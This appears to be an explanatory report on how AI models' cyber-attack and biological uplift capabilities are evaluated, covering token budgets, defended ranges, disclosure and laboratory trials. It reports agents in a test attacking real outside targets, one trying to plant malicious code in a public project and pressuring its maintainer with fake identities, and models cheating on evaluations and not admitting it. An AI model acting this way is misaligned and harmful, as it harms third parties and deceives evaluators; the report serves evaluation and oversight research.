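A test without defenders is a poor measure of whether a model could attack a well-defended company. This hardly mattered when models were weak, because they failed even without defenders. Success is harder to interpret, because the model may have scanned every computer at once or guessed hundreds of passwords, which could have got it caught within minutes on a real network.

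In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The average success rate rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks, but only from 51% to 52% on evasion tasks. Anyone who looked only at the network attacks, which GPT-6 Astra had mastered, would miss that it still failed at evasion almost half the time.

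Evidence on well-protected targets is mixed. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened ones, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concludes that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model took less than 12 hours to develop an attack that gave a user extra privileges on a hardened operating system. Both findings could be right if Irregular's "fully hardened" is a stricter standard. Breaking a hardened product also differs from staying inside a network while a security team tries to remove the intruder.

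### Has AISI built its defended ranges?

Ghanem's February 2025 description of AISI's approach to range design already included defensive tools. In April 2026, AISI promised ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Three months later, AISI wrote that its ranges "currently lack" active defenders and defensive tools.

AISI has delivered part of what it promised with the hardened network that two OpenAI models broke into. But as of 25 November 2026, no title or summary on its blog mentioned results from a cyber range in which defenders respond to the attack.

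AISI has also tried models on a defended system that wasn't built as a test. In an exercise published in July 2026, its engineering, security and cyber teams spent two weeks using models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of AISI's research platform. They found several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The exercise is weak evidence of what a model could do alone, because staff worked with the models to find and fix faults. It also didn't produce a score for comparing models.

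A responsive defence is hard to standardise. When a model triggers an alert, the range could end the attempt, lock one account or wait an hour to simulate an analyst reading the alert. Each choice would give a different score, and real companies' responses vary just as much. An easier first step would be to run detection software on the existing ranges without letting it intervene. AISI could then report how many successful attacks would have triggered an alert, and how early, while keeping its old scores comparable.

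### Agents that attacked real targets

In July 2026, AISI was comparing an existing range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. It gave the agents open internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test.

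Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The overall rate was 8%, but the rate for Mythos 5 was about one in five, or 9 of its 43 runs. Those runs were not fully independent, since some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The attempt closely resembles the poisoned update that DeepMind's basket would miss. Watching what models try may therefore give test designers ideas that records of past attacks would not.

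Mistakes in the set-up contributed to the attacks on outside targets. In some runs, the instructions led the agent to believe it could only succeed by going beyond the task, but agents also attacked outside targets in runs where they had the instructions they needed. The safety arrangements around a test can go out of date, as its tasks can. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

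AISI now requires a justification for internet access and is adding live monitoring and checks that each task has an intended solution. Restricting access makes a test safer but less realistic, because real attackers can use the internet. Evaluators could restore some realism by putting copies of useful tools and websites inside the test network.

On 28 September, two months after detecting the incident, AISI published a simulation-based evaluation of whether models carry out supply-chain attacks without permission. AISI responded much faster than MITRE did to the Claude Code campaign, but it had the advantage of seeing the behaviour in its own logs. In the evaluation, GPT-6 Astra carried out these attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The evaluation does not measure how much a model could help an attacker.

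### When a model cheats

Agents also break the rules in less dramatic ways. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked tried, at least some of the time, to get the answer by going outside the task's scope or doing something forbidden. Some searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked computers that weren't targets or probed the testing software.

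AISI used another AI model to look for cheating in the records of each attempt. That monitor may miss cases, so the true rates could be higher. Asking the tested models about cheating was unreliable, because they did not consistently admit to it and described it as wrong less than half the time.

A model can pass a task by cheating when it would otherwise have failed, and evaluators have to decide how to count that result. METR's (2026) estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at a 50% success rate depended almost entirely on this decision.

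| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which can understate a model's ability because a model that cheated might also have managed the task without cheating. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for looking up an answer. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of METR's long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

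Cheating is harder to score in hacking tests, because criminals don't follow rules of engagement. A model that finds the answer on a website has shown little hacking ability, but one that breaks into the testing software to steal it may have done something harder than the task. Evaluators should report such break-ins separately, as evidence of an ability they hadn't planned to test.

AISI manually reviews transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated the results. This review delays results while developers are releasing models quickly. AISI expects its methods to become less effective as models find ways to cheat that are harder to detect.

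## How much effort evaluators need to match a determined attacker

AISI caps each task at 2.5 million tokens to keep its time horizons comparable, but tests run under that cap miss much of what the best models can do. In 2026 AISI raised the cap in two studies to find out how much. The extra tokens cost only a few dollars per attempt, so an attacker could easily buy them.

### Raising the budget 10 to 50 times

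Evaluators limit how long an agent can work, usually by capping its tokens, turns, running time or cost. These caps used to matter little, because older models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so more time didn't help. But AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular from March 2026, found that models released around November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

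AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so both also let it condense its earlier work and continue.

Success rates kept rising as the token budget grew, and they rose more for newer models. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget went from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't solve those tasks.

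Each doubling of the token budget raised AISI's success rates by about the same number of percentage points. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens takes a little over four doublings, so the same improvement again would take a billion tokens per attempt. The study had too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely. It also couldn't fully separate the models' contribution from the scaffold's, although newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold.

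AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, shows what the cap does to time horizons at an 80% success rate.

| | 2.5 million tokens per task | 50 million tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| The current frontier | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

The 14-hour figure is rough, since AISI's longest task in May took experts only 12 hours.

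The larger budget also makes progress look faster, even with the same models. For models released over the previous year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because the small cap limits the newest models most. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months under the small cap, as AISI estimated in February. A trend 60% steeper would double it about every 2.9 months, so over a year it would grow about 17-fold instead of 6-fold.

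### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed to complete a task with the time a skilled person would take, using 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. When a task takes a person ten times as long, an agent needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. As a rule of thumb, AISI puts a one-minute task at thousands of tokens, an hour-long task at millions and a week's work at billions.

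A cap of 2.5 million tokens is plenty for a ten-minute task but can stop an agent partway through a six-hour one. The agent then scores zero, even if it was making good progress, just like an agent that made none. No model finished "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI recommends reporting capability as a curve that shows the score at each budget. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the last score is only a lower bound, because a larger budget would probably raise it. A flat curve is better evidence that the model has reached its limit, but only with the scaffold and instructions used in the test.

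Running every test until the curve flattens could be very expensive. AISI is trying to work out the smallest budget that gives an informative result, and to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. Some tasks may need very large budgets. In a test by the research group Epoch AI, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on rebuilding existing software, work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

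More tokens don't help with every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) found that the open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash got better at hacking challenges with a larger budget. But doubling its budget for investigating recorded break-ins raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

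Evaluators also have to decide whether to use their tokens on one long attempt or several shorter ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with between 100,000 and 100 million tokens. The agents kept finding better solutions, but each tenfold increase in tokens eventually produced a smaller improvement. Past a certain point, starting again improved the results more than continuing. An evaluator with 100 million tokens may therefore get better results from several fresh attempts than from one long one.

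### What a success costs

Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an evaluator tests a model on one difficult task with four different caps.

| Token cap (invented figures) | Average cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $1 | 1% | $100 |
| 10 million | $4 | 10% | $40 |
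| 50 million | $15 | 30% | $50 |
| 100 million | $28 | 32% | $88 |

The cost per success is lowest at a cap between the two extremes, because almost all attempts fail under the smallest cap, and under the largest most of the extra money goes on attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found this kind of dip in their own results on difficult tasks, and suggest using it to choose a budget that captures most of a model's ability without wasting money.

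The cheapest cap is a good choice if the attacker can keep trying. In the example, four attempts with the 10-million cap cost $16 and have a 34% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. One attempt with the 50-million cap costs $15 and has a 30% chance. But if the attacker gets only one attempt, the larger cap makes success three times as likely for an extra $11. Evaluators who stopped at the 10-million cap would report a 10% success rate and badly underestimate the danger to a target that allows only one attempt.

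The average cost per success can also be much lower than the cost of the last few successes. Kassianik and colleagues compared two spending limits for DeepSeek v4 Flash on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. Raising the limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt increased the success rate from 76.1% to 86.4% and the average cost per solved challenge from $1.03 to $1.45, which works out to about $4.60 for each additional challenge solved. That is still very little for an attacker who needs a skill that one of those additional challenges tests.

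AISI's attempts were also cheap with its larger budget of up to 50 million tokens, costing about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's attempts ranged from under $1 on easy challenges to nearly $100 on a few hard ones. The total is higher because evaluators need many tasks and several attempts at each. At $10 an attempt, running all 96 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks five times would cost $4,800. With 20 times the token budget, it might cost $96,000, which is a lot for one test but less than a fifth of the annual salary that DeepMind assumed for one security expert.

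### When repeated attempts stop helping

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a system on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, so the attacker has about a 64% chance of getting in at least once. At $10 an attempt, the 20 attempts cost $200. A report that gave only the 5% figure would greatly understate how useful the model is to an attacker.

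The calculation fails if earlier attempts change how the target responds to later ones. A login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords, or a website may block the attacker's internet address. If one mistake locks the attacker out for good, the chance of success stays at 5% however much money they have. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) calls such targets "stateful". A program the attacker has copied onto their own computer is non-stateful, because they can attack it a thousand times without anyone noticing.

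Lockouts protect a particular victim better than they protect potential victims as a group. A criminal who doesn't care which company pays can try 20 companies once each, and has the same 64% chance of getting into at least one if the companies are equally vulnerable and don't warn each other. A spy who needs one ministry's files can't do that, but could practise on a copy of the ministry's systems, though the copy might not match the real ones.

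Attempts are also often not independent. An average success rate of 5% could mean that a model has a 5% chance on every task, or that it always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others. Twenty attempts at each task would help a lot in the first case and not at all in the second. Evaluators can show which is true by publishing results for each task.

### Attackers who improve their own agent

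A determined attacker would do more than repeat the same attempt. Wei and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, tested five ways in which an attacker could improve an agent without help from a human expert or a stronger model:

- letting the agent attempt a task several times
- letting it take more steps in each attempt
- having the model rewrite its instructions after a failure
- training the model on its own successful attempts
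- having the model redesign the agent's workflow, such as how it plans and uses tools

Researchers tested ways to improve a hacking agent that ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They used hacking exercises from a competition for high-school students, keeping 54 for training and practice and another 36 for testing. The original agent solved an average of 58% of the test exercises in one attempt. With eight hours on a single high-end graphics processor, which would cost less than $36 to rent, the best method raised that rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%, or about eight more exercises out of 36.

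Some of the gain comes from allowing more attempts, since the 58% baseline counts only one. But rewriting the instructions after each failure worked better than repeating the attempt unchanged, and took little extra compute. Training the model on only 33 successful attempts also helped. Too much training made its solutions less varied, so repeated attempts helped less.

The best method depends on how many attempts the target allows. Rewriting instructions after a failure is little use to an attacker who is already locked out. Training and redesigning the workflow happen before the attack, so they can help when only one attempt is allowed, but they use more computing power. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend separate risk assessments for targets that allow repeated attempts and targets that allow only one. None of the seven earlier evaluations they list, including some by OpenAI, Anthropic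 and AISI, let the agent rewrite its instructions, train itself or redesign its workflow.

The 40% figure is out of date. Alibaba released the model in late 2024, and current models would probably solve nearly all the exercises on the first attempt. But two studies from 2026 suggest that newer models still gain from this kind of work on harder tasks.

In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that analyzes its failed attempts and revises its own scaffold. They tested it with four newer models, including Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, on capture-the-flag tasks, known software flaws and simulated break-ins. With up to 16 attempts per task, its success rate was on average 13.6 percentage points higher than that of the original agent, which made 16 attempts with an unchanged scaffold. The gains ranged from 5 to 39 points, and the self-revising agent used fewer tokens overall.

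The original agent gained only 1.4 points between its fourth and sixteenth attempts, but the revised agents scored well above that plateau. A flat curve may therefore show only the limit of one scaffold, which an evaluator could easily mistake for the limit of the models' ability.

The other study, *SelfOp* (2026), changed even less. It kept the model and scaffold fixed and had the agent improve its own task instructions and reference documents. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate rose from 38% to 55%, and the larger GPT-5.4's rose from 49% to 67.5%. The improved small model therefore beat the unimproved large one, but an evaluator who tested both models only in their original form would have ranked the small one lower.

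Neither study repeats the Princeton experiment exactly. CyberEvolver also relies on being able to fail several times at the same target, so its results don't show how much the method would help against a company that locks intruders out.

### What an ordinary attacker can afford

Attackers can make all these changes to an open-weight model without a developer seeing their prompts or banning their account. The danger depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In mid-2026, AISI put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

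How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on capture-the-flag tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the cyber ranges, it only matched Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so they may be slightly better than these results suggest.

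The open-weight models were also cheaper. The table uses the prices advertised by each model's developer.

| Model | Range run of 100 million tokens | Capture-the-flag task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The task cost comparisons are between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, and between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. They include only tasks that both models in the pair solved every time.

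For $1,000, an attacker could buy about 20 range runs with GLM-5.2 or more than 800 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But a successful attack can still be expensive even when each run is cheap. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on "The Last Ones" than Claude Sonnet 4.5 had, and hundreds of runs won't help if it always gets stuck in the same place. Opus 4.6 failed to complete the attack in ten attempts, which cost about $850 in total.

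Kimi K3's one complete attack on the range seems to put open-weight models even closer to the frontier, but the model was much further behind at writing exploits. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of that software, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. A criminal therefore loses less capability by using an open-weight model to attack a weakly protected office network than to break into a modern browser.

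### What developers disclose

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared how eight developers described their elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported some of their methods. The institute entered "Not Mentioned" for the other five: Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) repeated the comparison with evidence up to 3 June 2026 and added the French company Mistral. Meta now described its methods in detail. xAI said only that it had tested versions without safeguards, and the other four developers still disclosed nothing.

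| Developer and model | What the developer disclosed about its cyber tests |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Ten attempts per challenge on Cybench |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Success within 12 attempts on capture-the-flag tasks; a version that refuses less for outside testers |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Results with and without an extended reasoning mode; a custom scaffold |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Success within 1 to 30 attempts on Cybench; condensed history for long tasks |
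| xAI, Grok 4.1 | A version without safeguards |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral | Nothing |

The index assesses how clearly a developer explains its elicitation, so a good entry doesn't prove that the developer tried as hard as an attacker would. Methods described in similar terms can also produce very different scores. Anthropic made ten attempts per challenge and reported the average success rate, while OpenAI counted a task as solved if any of 12 attempts worked. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt, Anthropic's method would give a score of about 5% and OpenAI's about 46%.

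According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic ran its cyber evaluations of Opus 4.7 without extended thinking and at the default effort level, although the model had a separate tool for reasoning between steps. A determined attacker would presumably raise the effort level. Anthropic may have tested this and found that it made no difference, but a curve of performance against effort would have shown readers whether it did.

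More recent reports are also uneven. In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it gave the model five attempts at each ExploitBench flaw and combined the progress from all five. The model got a perfect score even at the lowest reasoning effort, so more effort couldn't have raised it, though OpenAI suspects that the model remembered some old flaws from its training data. On a newer version of the benchmark, which uses flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, GPT-6 Astra gained full control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens.

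Anthropic also reports ExploitBench results for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. These would be comparable with OpenAI's only if both companies had used similar limits and counted attempts the same way.

Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra doesn't report any token, turn or spending limits. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular adds that successful runs were much cheaper than with the older model, assuming the same price per token. Without knowing the limits, readers can't tell whether the model failed the other 140 challenges because they were too hard or because it ran out of budget. The omission is surprising because six months earlier Irregular had worked with AISI on the study that called for evaluators to publish this information.

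AISI has published a checklist of good elicitation practice and wants developers and evaluators to agree on common methods. The EU's code of practice already calls for signatories to match the capabilities of likely misusers, but a developer can't show that it has done so without saying how much it spent and what it tried.

### Does maximum effort overstate the danger?

Most attackers won't spend a billion tokens on one target or redesign an agent 16 times. If evaluators do, their results may describe a threat that only a few states pose, and a developer may restrict a model that ordinary criminals couldn't have misused in that way. Kassianik and colleagues make a related argument about security tests in general. Peak performance on a generous budget is useful to know, they argue, but it is little help in judging a model's value in everyday work, where every step costs money.

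The complaint is reasonable, but low-effort tests can also mislead. Kassianik and colleagues ended each attempt as soon as they detected a refusal. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 of its attempts at Cybench and scored zero, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% because it refused about nine times out of ten. These scores may accurately describe what a casual user gets from the public versions, but a refusal isn't evidence of inability, as Kassianik and colleagues acknowledge for Fable. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

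Evaluators could report results for several levels of effort, such as what a model achieves for $10, $1,000 and $100,000, with and without the best free scaffold. They could also say how many attempts the target allows. Officials worried about teenagers could then look at the $10 result, and officials worried about foreign intelligence services at the $100,000 one. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra already does something similar for jailbreaks, showing how often the model resists every attack as the attacker makes more attempts.

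Money is an imperfect measure of an attacker's resources. A skilled person can often see why an agent is stuck and redirect it without spending anything, while a novice with $100,000 may waste most of it.

Attackers' budgets also go further over time, because tokens get cheaper and anyone can use a better scaffold for free once someone posts it online. An ordinary criminal may be able to do things with a model next year that only a well-funded team can do with it this year. Maximum-effort results are therefore useful even to a developer that worries mainly about ordinary criminals, especially if it plans to publish the model's parameters.

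## Biological threats, where there are few attacks to learn from

Evaluators who test hacking ability can draw on thousands of misuse records and incident reports, but those who test biological risk have very few attacks to learn from, and governments keep many of the details secret. Biological evaluators also can't wait for another attack to correct their assumptions, because one attack with a contagious disease could kill a very large number of people.

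The best-known cases involve very different attackers. In the early 1990s Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with some trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons and failed. In 2001 someone posted anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory had sent it. The Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. None of them had help from AI, so these cases can't show which kind of attacker a model would help most.

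Evaluators therefore break an attack into broad stages, such as getting materials and doing the laboratory work, and ask which stages would stop a particular attacker. CSIS compares the attacker's resources to a ladder. A state laboratory already has most of the rungs and a novice has few, so a test should measure how many of the missing rungs a model supplies.

The most disputed factor is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) sorts it by how long it takes to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without, but learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. Estimates of which skills an attacker would need, and how far AI could replace them, come mostly from expert judgement.

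### From exam questions to laboratory trials

Early tests were based on the assumption that lack of knowledge was the attacker's main obstacle. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on which people with PhDs scored about 38%. Models passed that score in early 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60%.

A model that knows the facts may still be unable to plan an experiment, so AISI also had models write complete laboratory instructions and confirmed in a laboratory that some of them worked. Models began producing feasible instructions in late 2024. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts using only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Because this is a ratio of odds, if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have, not 47%.

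An attacker with good instructions can still fail if they can't tell why an experiment went wrong. Troubleshooting tests measure whether a model can help with this, as an experienced colleague would normally help a novice. In one method, described in *LABBench2* (2026), an expert plants an error in a set of instructions, describes the bad result it would cause, and asks the model to find the error. On another test, the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists in their own specialities in 2025.

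But experts wrote those questions, in technical language that a novice might not know how to use. Uplift trials don't assume that an attacker can get the same help from a model as a specialist. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, some with AI and some without. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests with an expert score, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

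The models often did better alone than when novices used them. The novices either asked poor questions or overruled good answers, so testing the models alone would have overstated what these users could achieve.

### Active Site's trial

The novices in these studies wrote plans and answered questions but did no laboratory work. The few studies that had put novices in a laboratory were tiny. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a later and much larger trial run by the non-profit Active Site.

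Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. They then worked alone in a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff gave them goals and equipment but no instructions.

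The five tasks were safe stand-ins for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

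| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The P value is the chance of seeing a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. The last row is weaker evidence than its P value suggests, because it excludes 25 people and is one of several comparisons.

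The main result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI raising it 2.6-fold. Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but far fewer people succeeded, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial was better at ruling out a very large effect. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) says such trials should be able to detect the smallest increase that would be a safety concern, and gives a fivefold increase as an example. A fivefold increase in this trial would have meant a success rate of about 33% in the AI group, well outside the confidence interval. A smaller increase could still matter if many people were trying.

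AI did seem to help people make progress. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is suggestive at best.

The participants were not much like determined attackers. They couldn't study the tasks outside the sessions, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. In other ways their work was easier than an attacker's, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and didn't ask anyone to complete the whole process from start to finish.

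### How good was the experts' judgement?

The trial also offered a rare chance to test experts' predictions. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many participants would complete the core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Median prediction | Internet only | AI and internet |
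|---|---|---|
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The groups were small, so the ranking could be partly luck. Still, biological threat models depend on this kind of judgement, and it did poorly here.

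The forecasters didn't change their view of the overall danger much. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That estimate covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

### Out of date on publication

Active Site's trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after it started. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors writes that four frontier models came out during the trial. Participants could use GPT-5 for only the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last five. By the time the paper appeared, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6.

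The delay before the trial was even longer. A team of four spent more than a year on the project, which cost $1.9 million. In its post, METR puts the cost of two leading biology benchmarks at $0.4 million and $2.9 million, and concludes that the main shortage is of people who can run trials well.

Newer laboratory evidence has been slow to arrive. In September 2026, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still cited the trial of mid-2025 models as evidence of AI's effect on novices' laboratory work. In November, the AI company Reflection reported a small trial of its Beam model, but participants only wrote plans, and the result was not statistically significant. Reflection's laboratory trials are at an early stage, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

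Reflection used Kimi K3 as the baseline for Beam, whereas Active Site's baseline was the internet alone. Reflection's choice makes sense for deciding whether releasing Beam would add to the existing danger. But if every developer compares its new model with the latest rival, a series of small increases could add up to a large one that no single trial would show. Including an internet-only group as well would show the total increase.

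### Can quick tests stand in for trials?

METR's post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quick tests that developers run on every model. The author accepts that this suits only releases that a developer can partly reverse, which rules out open-weight models.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift in the months between trials with a weighted sum of a model's benchmark scores, using weights derived from trials of older models. Evaluators would run a new trial as a spot check, or when the predicted uplift crossed a threshold.

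The formula needs far more data than anyone has published. Active Site let participants switch freely between models, so its trial produced one combined result and can't show how uplift rises with a model's benchmark score. Computer tasks are also a poor substitute for laboratory ones. Zhang and colleagues found a fourfold gain on computer tasks with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, but Active Site found no significant gain on its main laboratory measure with much the same models.

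There is also good reason to doubt that weights from 2025 would suit the models of 2026. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's chat logs and notebooks to find out why people had failed at assembling DNA. Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which a model could work out from the information provided. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, only 29 used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

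The models often gave bad advice, although Hong and colleagues' original figures had implied that 56 of the 60 participants chose correctly, which made poor laboratory technique look like the main problem. If all 60 had used a workable combination and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory, but it shows how much one kind of mistake could have lowered the result.

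The reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a formula based on the 2025 trial would probably underestimate them. But once the advice is reliable, practical skill may become the limit, and further gains on written tests would then add little.

The trial's records could make a useful quick test. Evaluators could give each new model the questions novices asked and check whether its advice would have worked. This would take days, and it would keep the novices' vague wording, which expert-written benchmarks lose. It couldn't show what the novices would have asked next or whether they could have carried out better advice.

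### Do the tests overstate or understate the danger?

People who think the tests overstate the danger argue that being able to write a plan doesn't mean being able to carry it out. CSIS stresses that AISI's 4.7-fold result was for written plans, and that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and a laboratory. Active Site's main result supports this view, at least for novices using mid-2025 models.

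*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan a complete DNA-assembly experiment. GPT-6 Astra, the best model tested, scored 30.6% overall. It failed all ten attempts at 14 of the 50 tasks that involved developing full instructions. It rarely lacked basic knowledge, but it missed checks that an experienced biologist makes routinely. A novice is unlikely to notice these omissions or to know which of ten plans is the good one.

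Others think practical skill is a weaker barrier than it looks. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, which students and amateurs learn all the time. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the internet-only group grew cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor. Few participants completed all three core tasks, which shows that the other skills were harder to pick up in eight weeks. But someone planning an attack could spend longer learning them.

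Robots may also do some of the laboratory work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to assemble DNA, and all three real runs succeeded once the model had corrected its errors. The model did worse in simulation, partly because it didn't always check its work, so the simulation understated what it could do. Three runs of one procedure are not much evidence, but they weaken the assumption that every attacker needs hands-on laboratory skill.

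One of OpenAI's latest evaluations measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out by itself (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). Real automated laboratories still depend on people. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a Chinese laboratory where AI agents plan experiments and run the equipment, but people built and restocked the laboratory and dealt with some of the breakdowns.

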